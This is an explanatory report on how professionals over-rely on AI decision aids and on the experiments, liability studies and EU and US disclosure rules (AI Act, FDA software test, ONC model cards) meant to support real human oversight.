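Professionals might still learn from results that a system is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they were doctors. Each participant decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. In fact, the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. After each decision, participants saw whether the patient had recovered.

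At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 (105 participants) | Experiment 2 (118 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| Share treated, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 78% |
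| Share treated, "less sensitive" | 56% | 37% |
| Rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The label affected what evidence participants collected. In the first experiment, they left an average of only three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they learned little about how such patients fared without the drug. But this lack of evidence can't explain the rating in the second experiment, where they left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated. Around 13 of those recovered anyway, yet participants gave a useless drug a rating of 47.

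Some participants may have misunderstood the scale and reported the percentage of treated patients who recovered instead of the drug's added benefit. That percentage was 70, close to the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients. This misunderstanding would not explain why participants rated the same drug about 20 points lower for patients with the other label.

The experiments don't show that doctors defer to AI in particular, because no group saw the same labels from a human source. In the same team's earlier work, lay people made similar mistakes with labels that the instructions did not explicitly attribute to AI. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification is reasonable when the disease is unfamiliar and nothing else is known about the patient. It becomes less reasonable after 60 results. A hospital should therefore not count on doctors to notice a faulty classification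 from their own cases. Someone has to compare outcomes between the patient groups it defines, separately for treated and untreated patients.

### Forced pauses

Cognitive forcing interrupts quick acceptance so that people have to think before they act. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to practices in medicine and aviation such as checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. It cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. The designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

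Raees and Papangelis also count cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects on reliance, but the evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods failed particularly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking, a group that may need the help most.

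A pause slows work less if it appears only when people are likely to accept advice too readily. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants whose trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before they could decide. The wait reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Showing participants with low trust the message "AI is thinking" for ten seconds did not reduce under-reliance.

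Radiologists in the German screening programme took a median of 30 seconds to read an untagged scan, so a ten-second pause on every such scan would add a third to their reading time. A targeted pause would add less, but the system would need to estimate how much each user trusts it at that moment.

Waiting also doesn't help someone who has nothing to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. A pause is probably most useful when the screen also shows something the user can verify quickly, such as the source passage for a legal claim.

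### Independent judgements and a tiebreaker

All the arrangements described so far leave one person to decide whether to believe the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a procedure that avoids this. A person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

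If a person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and all errors are independent, the accuracy of this procedure is

*h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

The three terms are the probabilities that the first person and the AI are both right, that only the person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with them, and that only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it. If the first person and the tiebreaker are each right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the result is 56% + 9.8% + 16.8% = 82.6%.

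Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on ten existing datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. Some were dermatologists or doctors who perform colonoscopies, but most were lay people who judged things like hotel reviews, headlines and deepfake videos. The researchers combined answers people gave without AI and compared the results with decisions people made after seeing AI advice. The tiebreaker procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

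The procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate on average because the AI was right 77% of the time. If these differences stayed the same, the procedure would be less accurate than ordinary advice if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time.

The difference comes from how each arrangement settles disagreements. People who received advice mostly kept their first answer. They adopted correct contrary advice in only 34% of such cases, but kept a correct first answer against wrong advice in 80%. Tiebreakers agreed with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and rejected its answer in 47% of the cases where it was wrong. In 1,000 average cases, the first person and the AI would disagree about 340 times, with these results:

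| Who settles the disagreement | Right decisions when AI is right (210 cases) | Right decisions when AI is wrong (130 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the advice | 71 | 104 | 175 |
| A second person, independently | 149 | 61 | 210 |
| Nobody: the AI's answer always stands | 210 | 0 | 210 |

On these averages, always following the AI would work as well as using a tiebreaker and would save the second person's time, but whether people or the AI do better depends on the task. People judging book reviews were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, while people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. A tiebreaker is useful mainly because it works reasonably well even when nobody knows in advance whether the people or the AI are better.

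The tiebreakers' 47% also shows that errors were not independent, since cases that misled the AI tended to mislead people too. In the example with 70% and 80%, replacing the assumed tiebreaker accuracy with the observed rates lowers the result from 82.6% to about 79.6%, slightly below the AI alone.

The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, so the comparison is partly between one person receiving advice and a small team. Berger and colleagues suggest using the best experts as tiebreakers, because they would see only disputed cases. In their analysis, the weakest third of participants gained 17 points over ordinary advice when paired with a tiebreaker from the strongest third. Pairing anyone with a weak tiebreaker made results slightly worse.

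Nobody in the study worked under this procedure. A tiebreaker who knows that every case is a dispute may judge differently, and a first reader may become careless if a colleague settles the difficult cases. The procedure also removes the first reader's authority to overrule the AI. A doctor who knows something the scan doesn't show would need a way to tell the tiebreaker.

### Blame for overruling the AI

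Professionals also consider what will happen to them if they overrule the AI and turn out to be wrong. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, an Axios report from November, describes experiments with mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the design of the main one, which appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI. These are the results for the brain bleed:

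| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Telling participants how often the AI raises false alarms made them less likely to rule against a radiologist who had disagreed with it.

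In every version, the radiologist had missed something real and the patient had suffered serious harm. The experiment therefore measures the penalty for overruling a correct AI. A radiologist who rightly dismisses a false mark will rarely appear in court, because nobody was harmed. A radiologist who thinks only about lawsuits would follow up almost every mark, since the patient bears the discomfort of the extra tests and others pay for them. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, told Axios he fears this kind of "defensive medicine".

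Real juries hear expert witnesses and deliberate, so the percentages are not forecasts of verdicts. Bettelheim notes that there are few precedents. Fear of lawsuits could still influence doctors, even if juries turn out to be more lenient.

The order of work may change the blame as well. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment from March 2026, in which 282 mock jurors read about the same brain bleed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% decided the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. This fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan without AI and then again with it. The experiment changed both the order and the number of readings, so jurors may have rewarded the extra effort rather than the order. In an interview with AJMC (2026), a journal on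 managed care, Bernstein acknowledged that reading twice takes longer.

### Does a logged warning protect the user?

*Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions permanently record AI findings on the images. In a lawsuit, the patient's lawyer can use this record to show that the radiologist dismissed a correct mark, the situation in which mock jurors were harshest. The record may help the radiologist a little if the AI found nothing either.

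The log's other contents could matter more. If it stores only the AI's mark and the radiologist's click on "dismiss", a careful decision looks the same as a careless one. A better log would include the radiologist's first reading, a short reason for the dismissal, and the AI's error rate for marks of this kind. The two juror experiments suggest that evidence of a separate reading and of the AI's error rate would help the defence. No experiment described here tested written reasons, and writing them takes time, so a hospital might require them only for high-risk findings.

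Deleting the AI's output would not be a good solution for hospitals, because they need it to audit the system and to show when a doctor was right to distrust it.

### Oversight in name only

Critics of human oversight argue that it can protect the organisations that build and buy AI more than the people the AI affects. For example, a provider might sell a hospital a system that makes mistakes, and the hospital might require doctors to use it and approve each output. If the doctors can't realistically detect the mistakes, their approval prevents little harm, but they get the blame.

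Good evidence supports the part about blame. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people saw doctors as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, and who wrote that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) also cites the 2024 policy of the American state medical boards, which holds the physician ultimately responsible for the use of AI, while accepting that physicians may be unable to explain how a system reached its recommendation. The head of an industry coalition says in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) that liability in most American states still falls on those who provide the care.

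The evidence on control is more mixed. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. Medical Economics cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that combining people and AI improved results when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

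These findings do not justify removing the person as a general rule. Participants in experiments usually have little information that the AI lacks, whereas a doctor can examine the patient and a benefits official can phone the claimant. In Berger and colleagues' data, people who received advice also kept 80% of their correct first answers, so they resist many errors. The criticism is strongest where the person has no extra information and approves outputs all day.

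*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes how the American Medical Association (AMA) wants to change liability. Its framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets contract clauses that make customers cover a vendor's losses. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AMA called for laws to shield doctors who use AI products as intended. If "as intended" meant accepting the output, the shield would give doctors another reason not to overrule the AI. To support oversight, the laws would also have to protect doctors who overrule it for a documented reason.

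### When a person can really oversee a system

Oversight needs time. Suppose an official has eight hours to approve 120 benefit decisions, and checking one properly takes 12 minutes. The official can check 40 and approves the other 80 without knowing whether they are right. Introducing AI does not automatically free up time for checking. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* finds little evidence on this, but cites a tool for prostate scans that did not reduce radiologists' workload and a sepsis model for children that increased it. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports widespread concern, rather than measured evidence, that time pressure makes doctors rely too much on AI.

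The person also needs information that helps them tell right outputs from wrong ones. Ashoo distinguishes three checks on a written medical answer: whether the sources exist, whether the AI has interpreted them correctly, and whether the conclusion follows and suits this patient. Checking a source takes minutes, but checking the conclusion can mean redoing most of the work. A deployer that budgets only for the quick check shouldn't say the answer has been verified.

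Professionals' own competence matters most when they disagree with the AI, and it can fade without practice. Berger and colleagues cite early studies in education in which people learned less when they relied on AI in place of their own effort, and others in which AI helped people who had first tried to solve the problem themselves. These studies are indirect evidence about experienced doctors, but they favour having professionals regularly record their own answer before seeing the AI's.

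Finally, the person needs the authority to overrule the AI without being punished for a reasonable decision. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial used this authority often, clearing most of the women with the highest risk scores. An official who has to ask a supervisor before rejecting a risk score, and who also has a daily quota, has much less authority in practice. Under the AMA's policy, a hospital or insurer that requires doctors to use a particular AI product should be responsible if that requirement leads to a harmful error.

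## What providers and deployers must disclose

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that takes effect in stages, turns some of these conditions for oversight into legal duties. The main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and software that ranks job applicants or assesses benefit claims. A law firm's drafting assistant normally falls outside this category, so these duties would not help the lawyers who use it.

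### Instructions for use

Article 13 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* lists everything the instructions must contain. The table shows how the items that matter most to professional users apply to a mammography tool.

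| Required in the instructions | Example | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy, with the measures used | Share of cancers caught and of healthy women cleared | Which measures to use (the text doesn't mention calibration) |
| Known and foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy | Worse results with a type of scanner missing from the training data | How hard the provider has to look for such circumstances |
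| Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" | Share of cancers caught in women with dense breasts | Which groups count, and when figures for them are appropriate |
| Information for interpreting the output, "where applicable" | How often regions with a score of 35% turn out to be cancer | Whether a general sentence in the manual is enough |
| Measures for human oversight | A setting that hides the marks until the radiologist has looked at the scan | Which measures are enough |
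| Changes to the system that the provider planned in advance | An update that gives more scans the top score | How the radiologists find out |

Article 13 does not clearly require a confidence score for each case. A provider could plausibly argue that a manual with accuracy figures and a description of the score is enough. A regulator could also plausibly reply that nobody can interpret a 35% score without knowing how often regions with that score are cancer, so a tool that shows only the number fails the general requirement.

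It would be more useful to require evidence of a confidence score's calibration and discrimination than to require the score alone. A provider could meet the weaker requirement by displaying an uncalibrated softmax output.

The instructions go to the deployer, which is the hospital rather than the radiologist. The hospital must make sure that staff use the system as instructed, but the Act does not require the known weaknesses to appear on the screen or each user to read about them.

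The requirement that the information be "correct" could matter as much as the list. Boeing's manual for Lion Air would have failed this requirement because it described the broken alert as working. Under Article 20 of the Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, disable or withdraw it and, where applicable, inform deployers. A provider that discovered a similar fault in a hospital alarm would find it hard to justify waiting for the next planned update.

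### People who can overrule the system

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override the output or decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Awareness may not help much, since doctors who had completed a course on AI still did worse when the AI's suggestions were flawed.

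Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the system appears to present a risk, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider.

The kind of quota described earlier leaves a benefits official no time to check most decisions. This arguably denies the official the "necessary support", but the Act sets no minimum time per case, so it doesn't clearly rule out such a quota.

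In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened the original Act's general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. They now only have to take measures to help staff develop that literacy. The stricter competence requirement in the Act's Article 26 applies only to people who oversee high-risk systems.

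### Postponed to 2027 and 2028

The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports, six days before many of those rules were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates in Article 113:

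- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services.
- 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

An official who uses a risk score for benefit claims may have to wait until the end of 2027 for the information that Article 13 requires, and a radiologist until August 2028. The wait could be longer for systems that are on the market before these dates, because they have a grace period and, under the Act, many of them have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

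The preamble to the amending law lists late technical standards among the reasons for the delay, along with the slow creation of national authorities and testing procedures. The standards matter because the Act's wording is general. They could specify, for example, which accuracy measures a provider must report and how it should test whether users understand the output. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers, so a standard that omitted calibration would make it easy for providers to ignore it.

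The amendments may also reduce the number of systems covered. AI used as a safety component of a regulated product can count as high-risk, but the new definition excludes systems intended only for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or performance optimisation. The provider determines the intended purpose. The European Commission can also limit some of the Act's requirements for products where other EU safety law gives equivalent protection.

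*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the less-noticed parts of the law, explains that legislators moved machinery to the group of products governed mainly by their own sector's rules rather than the Act, to avoid overlapping rules. An engineer who works with an AI-controlled machine will therefore have to look in the machinery rules for the equivalent of the Act's Article 13.

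### Labels that reveal the use of AI

Article 50, often called the Act's transparency article, has a different purpose. It requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot, and to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) two weeks earlier.

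Article 50 helps professionals who would otherwise not know that a machine produced a text or image. It does not help those who already know and must decide whether the output is right, because a correct summary and a wrong one would carry the same label.

### The American test of independent review

In the United States, a provider can sometimes avoid regulation by making its software easier to check. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

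1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets them independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A mammography tool fails the first condition, even if it explains its marks well. A program that recommends a lower drug dose and shows the patient's kidney results and the relevant guideline could meet all four.

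The FDA has advised providers to describe the software's purpose, inputs, logic and testing in plain language, and to point out missing or unusual data for the patient. Pointing out such data comes close to warning the clinician that the output may be wrong for that patient. The agency has also treated software for urgent decisions as failing the test of whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, because there is no time to do so. In January 2026 it relaxed its guidance and said it generally doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

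This gives providers a good reason to reveal the basis of a recommendation, but the test requires only that clinicians be able to review that basis. Providers do not have to show by experiment that clinicians who review it catch errors. The experiments on explanations suggest that clinicians may review the basis and still miss errors, since a clear and plausible reason can also make people accept a wrong answer.

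### The rise and fall of the source attributes

Hospitals also use many predictive tools that the FDA does not review. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency that certifies patient-record software, filled part of this gap for tools supplied as part of that software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. In 2021, 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians reported having it, according to survey data in the Federal Register (2025).

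Since January 2025, certified products that supply a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, have had to give users 31 "source attributes". These include who developed and funded the tool, its intended and unsuitable uses, the training data, the validation results and the plans for monitoring. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the information had to be in plain language but could be shown directly, behind a menu or through a link. A provider could therefore comply without putting any of it next to the risk score.

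In December 2025, ONC proposed to abolish these requirements, which its summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, calls the AI "model card" requirements. The summary lists them among cuts to a programme of 60 certification criteria, of which ONC wanted to remove 34 and revise seven. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC argued that the cards had no demonstrated clinical utility and cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label.

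ONC completed the rule in October 2026. It abandoned most of the other proposed cuts, removing 14 criteria and revising seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. But it abolished the model cards, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The model card requirement ends on 28 December 2026, less than two years after it began. A duty on developers to manage these tools' risks ends with it.

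Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a critical commentary, summarises ONC's final reasons for removing the model cards: clinicians rarely opened them during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments on the cards opposed their removal. Some argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

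The commenters have the better argument about who would read the cards. A doctor on a night shift has little reason to open one. Low use at the bedside shows that the cards do a poor job of warning clinicians, but they could still help a hospital committee reject a sepsis model that the developer never tested on patients like the hospital's own. ONC is right, though, that nobody has shown that hospitals with access to the cards bought better tools, and the rule will have been in force too briefly to find out.

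For tools that the FDA does not review, the nondiscrimination rule doesn't replace the cards, because a sepsis model can be equally inaccurate for every group of patients. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), written before the final decision, reports warnings that the change would remove the only federal transparency requirement for clinical AI inside certified record systems.

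### A stricter model from aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for more information about individual outputs than the AI Act does. In a 2024 concept paper, it gives guidance on machine learning that assists people such as pilots or air traffic controllers, or shares tasks with them. EASA asks developers to build systems that show the level of confidence in their output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty. The system should also monitor whether its inputs are within the conditions for which its performance is assured, and tell users when they are not.

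If a runway-detection system had been trained only on daylight images, a manual that complied with Article 13 would mention poor performance at night. Under EASA's approach, the system would also have to detect that it was receiving night images and indicate this in the cockpit, so the pilot would not have to remember the warning in the manual.

The concept paper is non-binding guidance, and it does not guarantee that such indications work. Conditions that nobody anticipated are hard to detect, and a confidence indication is useful only if it is lower when the system is wrong. Such rules are also easier to apply in aviation than in a hospital, because aircraft of the same type carry much the same equipment and pilots train on that type. Still, the guidance shows that a regulator can ask for case-by-case signals without prescribing a particular display.

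### Model cards and Model Facts labels

Google introduced the model card, mainly for developers, as a one- or two-page summary of a model's training data, intended uses and performance. A team at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) then created a version for clinicians, Model Facts, based partly on the fact boxes that summarise the benefits and risks of drugs. The first label was for the team's own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch. According to DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, the team later updated the label to cover ONC's 31 attributes, and anyone may copy and adapt it.

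The need for such a label is clearest when someone uses a model for the wrong purpose. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) gives the example of INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed treatment. Clinicians used it to help choose the first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. A confidence score might not have revealed the mistake, because the tool could be accurate for its intended purpose.

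In the second half of 2024, Mingels interviewed eight clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI, nearly all of them in Dutch. Each participant looked at three descriptions of the same model, the third of which followed TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for academic papers about prediction models.

| Format | Intended readers | Participants' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developers | Least wanted of the three |
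| Model Facts | Clinicians | First page liked most, but it lacked the number of patients in the training data and the criteria for including them |
| TRIPOD-AI | Readers of research papers | Familiar and more complete, but partly too technical |

Clinicians mainly wanted to know whether their patient resembled the patients in the training data. One asked whether a model trained only on patients with one stage of cancer would still work for the next stage. Clinicians also asked how many patients the data included, as a sign of reliability. But even a large dataset may contain few patients with the relevant combination of illnesses.

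Participants found the AUC hard to apply. One clinician pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still have the wrong balance of sensitivity and specificity for a particular decision. Participants preferred figures such as false positives and false negatives, which clinicians already knew from their training. These figures may not hold at another hospital, because the share of alarms that are false depends on how common the illness is. A label should therefore either state what share of patients were sick in the data behind its figures or let the hospital enter its own share.

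The groups disagreed about how to enforce a model's limits. AI experts thought it safest for the software to block predictions for patients outside the intended population, but some clinicians wanted to make that decision themselves. One observed that some people in their sixties function like someone over 80, while some 72-year-olds seem younger than they are. Clinicians also doubted that anyone would read pop-up warnings. A compromise might be to let clinicians continue after a prominent notice that the developer has not tested the model on such patients, and to record how often they do so.

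Participants wanted a short summary inside the software, with further detail available on request. Several clinicians said that they or their colleagues would not have time to read much. Such layers are sensible, but the first layer has to contain the information that would change a decision. If the summary gives the accuracy and leaves the main weakness two clicks away, most users will see only the accuracy. (An overall accuracy figure by itself did not improve people's decisions in the experiment on display formats.)

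These interviews show what people asked for but don't show whether it would improve their decisions. Of the 26 clinicians invited, 18 declined. Those who took part worked in specialist centres and had all encountered AI before. Everyone saw the three formats in the same order. The researchers thought many of the clinicians knew too little about AI to describe all their needs, so they also interviewed AI experts.

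### Incomplete and unread documents

Required documents can still omit important information. The AI experts in the Dutch interviews complained that developers often describe limitations too vaguely. One explained that developers without clinical training find it hard to judge which limitations are critical. Mingels also cites research showing that developers often fail to follow reporting standards, and a study in which readers did not understand the performance table on a Model Facts label. The review of sepsis models mentioned earlier found that calibration is often missing too.

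These documents are also weak because providers usually write them from their own tests. Even a complete label for Epic's original sepsis model could have repeated the company's own AUROC, although independent researchers, who defined sepsis differently, found a much lower one. Labels therefore need to state how the provider defined the outcome, and buyers still need tests on local patients.

There is less evidence on whether front-line users see the documents. ONC's statement that clinicians rarely opened them is believable, since a link in a menu is easy to overlook when there is so much else on the screen. But the commentary on the rule gives no rate, and a clinician may only need to open a document once. Asking users what the tool's main limitation is would be more informative. If they know it from training or from a note beside the score, it doesn't matter that they never opened the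 document.

### Costs, secrets and paperwork

The argument for mandatory disclosure is that providers have information buyers lack. A provider knows which hospitals supplied its training data and where the model failed in testing. A buyer cannot discover this from a demonstration, and a provider with poor results has little reason to volunteer them. If disclosure is optional, careful providers also find it harder to prove that their products are better.

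Cost is a fair objection, especially for small companies. The American government expects its deregulatory rule to save $1.55 billion, but that figure includes many cuts unrelated to AI, so it doesn't measure the cost of the model cards. Abolishing a standard document also moves some of the work to buyers. Suppose a provider needs 300 hours to prepare and maintain a full description. If 200 hospitals each need ten hours to request and compare the same information, that takes 2,000 hours in total, and the provider still has to answer them.

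Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to disclosing most of the items on these lists. A provider can report error rates, which groups of patients the system wasn't tested on, and when it is known to fail, without publishing its code or the model's parameters. Details of the training data are more sensitive, because a competitor could learn which hospitals or data suppliers to approach. A summary of the patients' ages, illnesses and countries would usually tell a clinician enough without naming those sources.

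A more serious risk is that providers and deployers comply only on paper. A provider can list 40 limitations in small print, and a hospital can file the list and hold its doctors responsible for knowing what it says. Longer documents may make this worse by hiding the few limitations that matter. Regulators could reduce the risk by requiring providers to test whether typical users understand the instructions, much as manufacturers test whether people can operate a device safely.

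Even without a federal requirement, American hospitals can demand the information. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and to require new answers with every model update. Large hospital groups can insist on these terms. Small hospitals lose the most when the standard label disappears, because they have less bargaining power and, as the study of readmission scores in Tennessee showed, may also have too few patients to check the model themselves.

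Nonalgorithmic also recommends that hospitals record overridden alerts, reversed outputs and the time each review takes. Its example is an American pilot scheme in which AI helps to decide whether Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, will pay for certain treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. Clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. This shows how much the outcome depended on human review, which the provider could not have documented before the scheme began. It is not necessarily an error rate, since the AI may have been right to pass doubtful requests to a person. The public learned of the figures only because a campaign group obtained the records through a lawsuit.
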